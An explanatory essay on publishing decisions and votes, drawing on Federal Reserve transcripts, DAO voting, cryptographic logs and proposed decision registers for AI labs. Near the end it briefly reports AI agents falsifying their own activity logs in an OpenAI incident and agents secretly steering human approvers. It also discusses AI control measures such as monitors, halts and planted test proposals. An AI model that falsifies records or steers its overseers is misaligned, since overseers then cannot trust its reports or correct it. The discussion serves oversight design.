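The resolution therefore serves as a row of an authority map, an entry in a list of holders and a decision record. If an Apache project started using an AI agent recklessly, a volunteer would know whom to ask about the policy, and whom to approach if Genender did not reply. The board also meets Bovens's definition of a forum, because it can give Genender instructions and remove him.

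The public does not see minutes until the board approves them, typically at its next meeting. Before then, only the foundation's members may have access to a draft. This resolution was online by 19 August, four weeks after the vote. Apache warns that its web pages may omit parts of the original minutes, so a careful reader would check the full version.

The resolution does not record why the board wanted the office, whether it considered anyone else, or what the directors said before they agreed. It gives Genender "primary responsibility" for AI policies but does not specify whether he can stop a project that ignores them or has to ask the board to do it, which would matter most in a dispute.

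## What are the costs of making decisions and votes public?

Apache's published resolution leaves out what its directors said before they voted, and that may be sensible. People who know outsiders will read their words may stop saying what they think. Publicity can also make votes easier to buy, expose officials to threats and help an organisation's rivals. If the pressure is strong enough, people may make their real decisions where nobody keeps a record.

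### Conformity

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception to economists' common assumption that an employer does better by knowing more about what an employee does. Knowing whether an expert turned out to be right is useful, but her advice may get worse if the employer can also see what she advised.

Prat's example works for an AI lab. Suppose an adviser must say whether a strange test result comes from a real flaw in a model or a glitch in the test. The two are equally likely, and the board eventually learns which it was. Half of all advisers are skilled. A skilled adviser always recognises a real flaw but recognises a glitch only half the time. An unskilled adviser is right half the time in both cases. The adviser does not know whether she is skilled, but she wants the board to think so.

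If the board can see her advice and assumes that it is honest, it will judge the chance that she is skilled as follows:

| Her advice | It was a real flaw | It was a glitch |
|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | 67% | 50% |
| "Glitch" | 0% | 50% |

An adviser never looks worse for saying "flaw" than for saying "glitch", and she may look better. So every adviser says "flaw" whatever she believes, and is right 50% of the time. The board also learns nothing about which advisers are skilled.

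If the board learns only whether she was right, it puts the chance that she is skilled at 60% if she was right and 40% if she was wrong. She therefore does best by following her own judgement, which is right 62.5% of the time.

The problem arises because skill is much more apparent in one kind of case than in the other. If skilled advisers recognised at least 75% of glitches, they could safely be honest in public, and the board would learn more about them by seeing their advice. Prat also found that the fear of being proved wrong discourages conformity, and concluded that organisations should not reveal a decision before its consequences are known.

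Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that judging experts by results can also encourage them to choose whatever is most likely to be correct, which is a poor rule when one mistake does far more harm than the other. An adviser who wanted to be right as often as possible would approve a model with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

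The best evidence on conformity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most of them discovered that staff had kept transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

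*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared 72 meetings held before and after the change, between 1989 and 1997. Members became less willing to disagree openly with Greenspan's proposals. The working paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found this for both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy. But the study had no comparison group, and the economy was changing over the same years, so members may have had less to disagree about.

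Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, addressed this by comparing members with each other. They reasoned that newer members should react more strongly because they had more of a reputation to build. The table shows how newer members' behavior changed after 1993 relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the earlier average.

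| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance, so newer members probably used more numbers because they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they withdrew from the debate. The effect on dissent was small, and when Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, they found no statistically clear effect. The fall in questions is more worrying, because a newcomer's naive question may be the one that exposes a weak assumption, and a list of votes would not show that it went unasked.

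Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whose topics other members later took up. Newer members gained influence, including over Greenspan, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation at least matched the harm from conformity. Hansen and colleagues accept that this does not prove policy improved.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to answer that question in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. After the change, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, who had previously disagreed 29% of the time, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. But members also suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates, because they wanted to look competent and unbiased. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication made members more likely to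 recommend the right policy overall, but less likely to in booms. This estimate depends on a model of what the right policy was, so it is less secure than the finding that disagreement fell.

Publication did not permanently end dissent. Lacker (2024) notes that governors' dissenting votes virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, but that regional presidents, who knew the public would eventually read everything they said, dissented often during and after the 2007–2009 recession.

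### Votes that can be bought or punished

A secret ballot hides how a person votes and leaves her with no way to prove it afterward. Someone who pays for her vote cannot check that he got it, and an employer who threatens her cannot tell whether she obeyed. Secrecy therefore protects honest voters from pressure and gives buyers no reason to trust a voter who offers to sell.

An ordinary on-chain vote removes this protection, because anyone can look up what each address chose. A blockchain program can hold a bribe and pay it automatically to anyone who votes as the buyer wants, so the buyer and the voter don't have to trust each other.

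Votes may be cheap to buy. Suppose a proposal would cost a small token holder $5,000, and her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Selling her vote costs her 50 cents on average, so she gains by accepting a dollar. If thousands of holders do the same, the proposal passes and each of them loses $5,000 in exchange for a dollar.

People can be punished for how they vote in public, even where no market is involved. In *Why DAO governance is riddled with problems and voting is a farce*, Sun Yin asks how members can vote on anything meaningful when their colleagues can look up where they stand. Sun Yin works on Namada, a privacy project, and so has an interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable, because a contractor who votes against the budget of the team that hires her may not get another contract.

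### How encrypted voting works

Encryption can hide votes until the poll closes. Several key holders jointly create a public key, which voters use to scramble their choices. After the deadline, the key holders release what is needed to unscramble them, and anyone can count the votes. Snapshot has offered this as "shielded voting" since 2022, using technology from the Shutter project.

Hiding votes until voting ends stops people from copying early voters or buying just enough votes at the last minute. Humpy would have found it harder to judge how many tokens to buy before Compound's Proposal 289, but the opponents would not have known how close they were either. Hiding votes temporarily does little to prevent bribery or retaliation, because a vote buyer or employer can check how people voted once the votes are published.

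Other systems hide individual choices permanently. Suppose each voter encrypts a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. With a suitable form of encryption, written here as *E*, anyone can multiply the encrypted votes to get the encrypted total:

*E*(1) × *E*(0) × *E*(1) = *E*(2)

The key holders decrypt only the total and publish a mathematical proof that they did so correctly. Each voter also proves that her encrypted number is a 0 or a 1, so nobody can add extra votes by submitting, say, 500. Anyone can check the count, and individual votes stay secret unless the key holders collude to decrypt them.

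Even this may not hide much in a DAO, because voting power is public. In the earlier vote on a security audit, each of the three delegates had a different number of votes, so totals of 2.6 million for, 1.7 million against and 1.5 million abstaining would reveal how each voted. Secrecy works better when many voters hold similar voting power, but in most DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues measured, ten delegates held nearly all the delegated votes.

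A voter can also give up her own secrecy by showing a buyer the random numbers her device used to encrypt her vote, or by letting him watch her cast it. MACI, which grew out of a 2019 proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, lets a voter secretly replace her key, so a vote she shows to a buyer may not be the one that counts. MACI's coordinator can read the votes but cannot miscount them undetected.

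The computer scientist Bryan Ford prefers to give voters fake credentials. In the system he describes in *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (2026), a voter enters a private booth, where a kiosk prints one real credential and as many fakes as she wants. All of them appear to work, but only votes cast with the real one count, so she can hand a fake to anyone who pays or threatens her. In a user study, 96% of participants understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would create one in real life. About a quarter had experienced voter coercion or knew someone who had.

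Ford considers resistance to coercion "mandatory" for a democratic DAO and doubts that cryptography alone can provide it. As of July 2026, the kiosk was a prototype, and it requires voters to turn up in person, which would be a large change for organisations that often don't know who their members are.

Permanent secrecy would seriously weaken accountability. Token holders could not check whether a delegate had voted as promised, and Bongaerts and colleagues could not have discovered how rarely Andreessen Horowitz's affiliates opposed the firm at Uniswap.

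### Threats and unfair blame

Naming the person who made a decision also tells angry people whom to threaten. The risk is greater for someone who can act alone or holds a treasury key, because an attacker may gain more by frightening that person than by exploiting the code. Some people avoid the exposure by staying anonymous, as three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders did in 2025. Potential advisers who value their privacy may refuse the work altogether.

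Someone publicly named as responsible for a decision can also be blamed for other people's mistakes. If the head of safety signed the release of a model that later did harm, most readers will remember the signature and forget everyone else who contributed. A head of safety who expects this may refuse to approve anything risky, however worthwhile. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing to treat the sickest.

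They propose that a review should judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Reviewers would check whether the decision maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A good record would protect someone who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. This should work before a board or regulator, but newspapers and online crowds do not have to follow the same rules.

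### What rivals and attackers learn

According to Sun Yin, a DAO failed to buy a copy of the US Constitution in 2021 because its bid was transparent. A rival who can see how much money a bidder has knows roughly how much to bid to win. A rich enough rival might have won anyway, but few bidders would choose to reveal their limit.

A list of powers is much less sensitive. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that it discloses how a lab is governed rather than what its models can do, and a competitor cannot build a better model by learning who approves releases. The list might be more useful to an attacker. The fictional lab's map shows that only the team that launched an agent can halt it, so an attacker would know whom to impersonate and might strike while that team is asleep. The lab can keep phone numbers, staff rotas and the location of keys private, but it should appoint a backup rather than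 hide the lack of one, since former employees will know about it anyway.

Delaying disclosure can protect information that loses its value quickly. Prat describes a proposal to make American investment funds disclose their holdings more often, but usually after a delay of about sixty days, so that other traders could not copy them or buy ahead of them.

### Structures that exist only on paper

The same funds show how people adapt to disclosure. When Prat wrote, they had to publish their holdings only every six months, so a manager could rearrange the portfolio just before the reporting date and change it back afterwards. An organisation can do something similar with its governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of committees that have no influence, and of objections that staff record only after the decision, when it is too late to affect it.

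Real discussion may also move into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits do not seem to explain the results of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when the researchers excluded the governors and looked mainly at the regional presidents. But someone reading the transcripts would have missed part of how the committee reached its decisions.

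Formal votes showed even less disagreement. Iaryczower and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did. Similarly, Meade (2005) reports that US Supreme Court justices in the late 1800s dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. A group may have good reasons to appear united in public, such as making a policy credible, but outsiders then underestimate its members' doubts.

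AssangeDAO moved its money as well as its discussions out of public view. It raised more than $50 million in cryptocurrency in early 2022 to support the legal defence of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. One of its organisers said that the funds went into an off-chain foundation because the blockchain was transparent. That may have protected the campaign, but contributors could no longer follow the money on a public ledger or control it by voting.

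Publishing more rules will not solve this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Setting up another committee would not easily raise that number. Staff could still invent trivial challenges to improve it, so an outsider would need to examine some of the cases.

### Whose decisions to publish, and when

The case for making decisions and votes public is strongest when someone uses power on behalf of others. Legislators vote in public so that their constituents can judge them, while constituents vote in secret because they represent only themselves. A DAO could follow the same rule by publishing delegates' votes and encrypting those of ordinary holders. The rule is harder to apply to someone like delegate B in the audit vote, who used 1.7 million tokens of their own. Delegate B represents nobody else but has a lot of power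 over other people's money, which seems enough reason to publish the vote.

Public votes can also lead representatives to put their own constituents ahead of the whole organisation. Iaryczower and colleagues found that regional presidents became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts once they knew the public would read the transcripts. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether their job is to represent a region or the country.

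An organisation can often publish a staff member's role instead of their name. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of whoever made a decision or overrode a warning, but disclose objectors' names only to an independent supervisor. This protects a junior researcher who objects and still identifies the executive who went ahead. It would not protect her if her team were so small that everyone could guess who objected, and it depends on a supervisor the executive cannot dismiss.

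Another compromise is to delay publication. Prat notes that citizens in Sweden have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee argues freely on the first day of a meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after the meeting.

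An AI lab could use the same separation, but an eight-year delay would be too long, because by then the model would be obsolete and the people who approved it might have left. The Swedish rule would also be too slow for a dangerous release, because outsiders would learn of the decision too late to object. The lab could announce before the release who will decide on it, publish the reasons soon afterwards, and keep the early arguments private.

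## How could a lab or foundation keep such a record, and would it need a blockchain?

A lab or foundation could start with a few web pages: an authority map, a dated list of office-holders, and an entry for each important decision. It is harder to convince outsiders that nobody has changed old entries or left decisions out. A blockchain helps show that old entries haven't changed, as do simpler tools, but it barely helps show that no decisions are missing.

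### The proposal in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI lab to publish a governance map, their term for an authority map. The map would also show which body must be told about each override. Alongside it, a register would name one person responsible for each consequential decision. The register would include decisions made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because little may be left to decide by launch day.

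Each lab would also publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to check it, for example 120 days and 60 days. These figures would not show that the system is safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about "review debt", which builds up when a lab starts on its next model before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. They would have the lab publish in advance what it must finish before taking the next step. They expect labs to manipulate the figures, for example by starting to count the building time late, and would eventually have an outside supervisor measure both times.

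They also set a test for any lab that says someone can stop its systems. The lab must name the person, give the date the arrangement began, provide a number that outsiders can measure, and either identify a stop that somebody has used or tested or admit that nobody has done so. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays comes close to passing, but the dates are not public.

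The proposal starts with publication because one lab can do it alone, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. A contract would come next, letting an outside supervisor stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The labs would pay the supervisor through a shared fund, and its power to stop them would take effect only once enough labs had signed. Legislation would follow, because a lab facing an expensive stop could otherwise leave the contract or move the work abroad.

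Nobody has tested this scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it a start and accept that none of the theories they draw on shows it will work. They list fifty older safeguards, from juries to the cord that stops a Toyota production line, but as illustrations rather than evidence. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if labs adopted it. Britain's Senior Managers regime offers some evidence that naming responsible people helps inspectors, but regulators have backed that regime from the start.

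### One release from start to finish

At the fictional lab, the chief executive decides on releases, the head of safety can block them, and the board can override the block. Suppose the lab wants to release a model on 8 May. Under the lab's own standard, the model should exceed its permissions in no more than 1% of test runs. In the table, the supervisor gets the full record and the public gets a summary, following Rosenbacke and colleagues.

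| Step | Full record, for the supervisor | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, 2 May | The model exceeded its permissions in 6 of 400 runs (1.5%) | The lab tested the model and is withholding the details for 90 days, so that nobody can copy the failures |
| Objection, 4 May | A named evaluator asks for 2,000 more runs, because all six failures involved payments | Someone objected before the decision |
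| Block, 5 May | The head of safety blocks the release and gives her reasons | A block was in force |
| Override, 7 May | The board's papers, votes and reasons for overriding the block if the model cannot make payments | The board overrode the block, with the name of the chair who signed and the condition about payments |
| Release, 8 May | The chief executive's decision, and who can withdraw the model and how quickly | The chief executive's name, and a statement that the lab can still withdraw the model |
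| Review, 7 August | The extra runs found 44 failures in 2,000 (2.2%), and the board never answered the evaluator's request | The restriction on payments was reasonable, but the board should have answered the objection in writing |

In May, the board had some reason to think that the six failures were bad luck. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would fail six or more times in about 21% of 400-run tests. By August, the larger test had made that explanation very unlikely, but a fair reviewer would judge the board on what it knew when it decided.

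The public learns from the summary that someone objected in time, who overrode the block, and on what condition, but not whether the evaluator was right. Customers can check that condition by trying to make a payment. Under the proposal, the lab may withhold evidence for a stated reason and period, but it may never hide that an entry exists.

The supervisor who is supposed to read the full record will not exist until the labs sign a contract. Until then, a lab could show the record to evaluators working inside the company, although they cannot stop a release. A foundation could keep a shorter version covering the programme officer's recommendation, any conflicts of interest, who approved the grant, and what the recipient later achieved. Its auditor or an independent trustee could read the parts that would embarrass applicants.

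### Web page, signed log or blockchain

An organisation could keep these entries on an ordinary web page, on a public blockchain, or in a signed append-only log, which its keeper can add to but cannot secretly rewrite.

| | Web page | Signed append-only log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the organisation secretly change an old entry? | Yes, unless someone saved a copy | No, if outsiders keep the earlier signatures | No, in practice |
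| Can it show different readers different versions? | Yes | Yes, until they compare what they received | Only with great difficulty |
| Can it remove someone's name? | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the text outside the log | Yes, if it keeps the text off the blockchain |
| Can it prevent an unauthorised act? | No | Only if another system requires a log entry first | Yes, if a blockchain program controls the money or power |
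| Does it prove that an entry is true? | No | No | No |

A web page is enough for many foundations. Apache publishes its board's resolutions that way, and a reader who worries about later changes can save a copy. A signed log is worth the extra work when the organisation has a strong reason to alter old entries, as a lab might after an accident. It is also worthwhile when the organisation wants to keep an entry secret now and prove later what was in it.

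### How a hash exposes a changed entry

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one character produces a different code, and with a sound method nobody can find a second text that gives the same one. The fictional lab could publish the hash of its full record on 8 May and the record itself in August. If someone had changed "blocked the release" to "raised concerns" between those dates, the hash of the August record would not match the one published in May. The lab should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as "approved", and confirm the guess by calculating its hash.

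A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into one. With four entries, whose hashes are *H*₁ to *H*₄, the computer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

*H*₁₂ = hash(*H*₁, *H*₂)

*H*₃₄ = hash(*H*₃, *H*₄)

Top hash = hash(*H*₁₂, *H*₃₄)

Suppose a reader has entry 3 and wants to check that it is in the log. She calculates *H*₃ herself and gets *H*₄ and *H*₁₂ from the log. She uses these three hashes to calculate *H*₃₄ and then the top hash, which she compares with the one the lab published. This check requires only two hashes from the log, and each doubling in the number of entries adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore requires about 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

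A lab can prove with at most 21 hashes that a log of a million entries still contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order. The lab also signs each version of the tree's top hash, which commits it to that version and makes misbehaviour undeniable, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. A lab that makes 300 important decisions a year could publish all 300 hashes without a tree, but a tree would be useful for recording the actions of thousands of AI agents.

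Web security already uses logs like this. When someone visits a bank's website, their browser checks a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the site is genuine. Authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong people. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe a system that records certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested, though the system doesn't stop authorities from issuing them. They warn that a dishonest log could show different versions to different people. A lab could make this much harder by sending every top hash to its evaluators, a regulator and a newspaper, who could compare what they received.

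A lab could use an existing format. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to signed statements of any kind about a product, such as "release approvals". The log checks each statement against its entry rules and returns a receipt. The aim is that people who make such statements cannot "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". The design became a proposed internet standard in June 2026, and Microsoft runs a ledger for signed software that uses the same kind of receipt.

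### False and missing entries

A ledger cannot prove that its entries are true or that it includes every decision. If an evaluator ran 40 tests and wrote 400, the ledger will preserve the wrong number. Numbering the entries helps a little, because a reader who sees 41, 42 and 44 can ask about 43, but a decision that never received a number leaves no gap.

The certificate system deals with omissions by making unlogged certificates useless. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to reject them eventually, which would force certificate authorities to log everything they issue. A lab could similarly set up its computers to block any model launch, large training run or new agent permission that lacks a receipt from the log.

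This would miss a decision to let something continue, because that doesn't require a computer's permission. OpenAI's responders made such a decision on 27 June, when they advised that the cybersecurity evaluation did not need to be stopped.

An evaluator with internal access could look for such decisions in meeting notes, incident reports and computing bills, and then check whether they appear in the register. If the lab has left out a fraction *m* of its decisions and the evaluator checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one omission is about

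1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

With 60 random checks, the evaluator has a 95% chance of catching a lab that omits 5% of its decisions, and a 45% chance if it omits 1%. If the lab has hidden one embarrassing decision among a thousand, the chance is 6%. The evaluator should therefore start with incidents and overruled warnings, where the lab has the most to hide, and use random checks for the rest. Either kind of check can find an omitted decision only if it left some trace outside the register.

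### When a blockchain is worth using

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends blockchains when, for example, many participants do not want to rely on a trusted third party. It advises organisations to check first whether existing technology would work better. A lab's decision record has one main author, so it does not need thousands of computers to agree on each entry.

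The lab could still post its top hash to a public blockchain once a day, so that every reader sees the same one. It should not post the entries themselves, because data on a blockchain usually can't be removed, including mistakes such as a researcher's name included by accident.

A blockchain adds much more when a program on it holds the money. A public record would reveal the fictional programme officer's $2 million grant only afterwards, but a program that held the foundation's money could block any payment above her limit. Donors could read the limit in the program's code, though they would also need to check who can change that code.

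Most foundations would find this inconvenient, because they would have to hold the money as blockchain assets and recipients would have to accept them. A bank account that needs two signatures gives much of the same protection, although donors have to trust the foundation to keep the two-signature rule. A blockchain makes the most sense for a fund that already gives away cryptocurrency and whose donors do not know or trust its managers.

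An AI lab has less to gain from a blockchain. Its models run on ordinary servers, so a blockchain vote against a release would have no effect unless the staff obeyed it or the lab programmed the servers to enforce it. Even without a blockchain, the lab could require two people's keys to launch a model.

### Decisions made by AI agents

A register of human decisions will miss more and more of what happens at a lab if AI agents make many of its decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how labs are having agents do AI research, then check it, and perhaps soon make the decisions about it. At Anthropic, AI "led" 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the result. Anthropic's automated monitors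 flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

According to the public evidence, senior people still make the most consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues propose that each lab list the decisions it will not delegate to AI, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents, and report any case in which an agent makes one of them anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

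A person's signature may mean little if an AI agent prepared all the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person keeps formal authority while the agent has most of the real authority. The proposed remedy is to mix deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and publish how many the approvers reject. American airports similarly test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

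This is one of the few proposals that would measure real authority directly. The results would probably make approvers look more careful than they usually are, because people take more care when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. The lab should also publish how many sound proposals its approvers reject, since someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, evaluates AI systems and would be well suited to the outside checks they recommend, but a lab could begin without hiring anyone.

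The fictional lab could add a column to its authority map:

| Decision | What an AI agent may do |
|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Propose it |
| Release a model | Supply evidence |
| Halt a running agent | Halt it, and tell a person immediately |
| Restart a halted agent | Propose it |
| Weaken the monitoring of agents | Nothing |

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that labs might also let only people shut down an agent. That could be a mistake in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A monitor with the power to pause the agent could have acted sooner. But a misaligned monitor might use that power to disrupt safety research, so people need to see every halt and be able to reverse it.

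Someone must also answer for what each agent does. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. For example, an agent that summarises test results would stop after 90 days unless its owner renewed it, so it would not keep running after the owner left the company. A separate system would log each agent's actions, because agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs.

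### When to publish

Labs publish much of their safety information when they release a model. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, argues that this is a bad time to require more, because staff are already rushing to launch. They will hurry through any extra task and may waste safety researchers' time on it. Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from models that labs use internally, which can cause harm or be stolen before any release. One reader added that demanding more before a release might encourage labs to keep their best models to themselves.

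Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter. It would sometimes cover unreleased models, for instance one that a lab has used for a while and that is clearly more capable than anything it sells. The lab could hold back some details for a few months to protect its plans. A quarterly schedule would let staff write at a steadier pace, and a postponed launch would not delay the disclosure. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports already work somewhat like this.

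The drawback is that a new model may be in use for weeks before a report covers it. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is gradual and a lab's safeguards are strong enough for the models it might build in the next six months. That margin now looks hard to maintain. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double about every four months, and Greenblatt agrees that faster progress would require more frequent reports.

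The events at OpenAI between May and July 2026 involved no release, so a rule tied to releases would have required no report. A quarterly report for April to June would have had to cover the 27 June advice against stopping the evaluation. But if OpenAI had a month to write it, the report would have appeared at the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Preparing it might have led someone to question the advice in early July. A lab that reports quarterly would still need a much shorter deadline, like New York's 72 hours, for serious incidents and overruled warnings.
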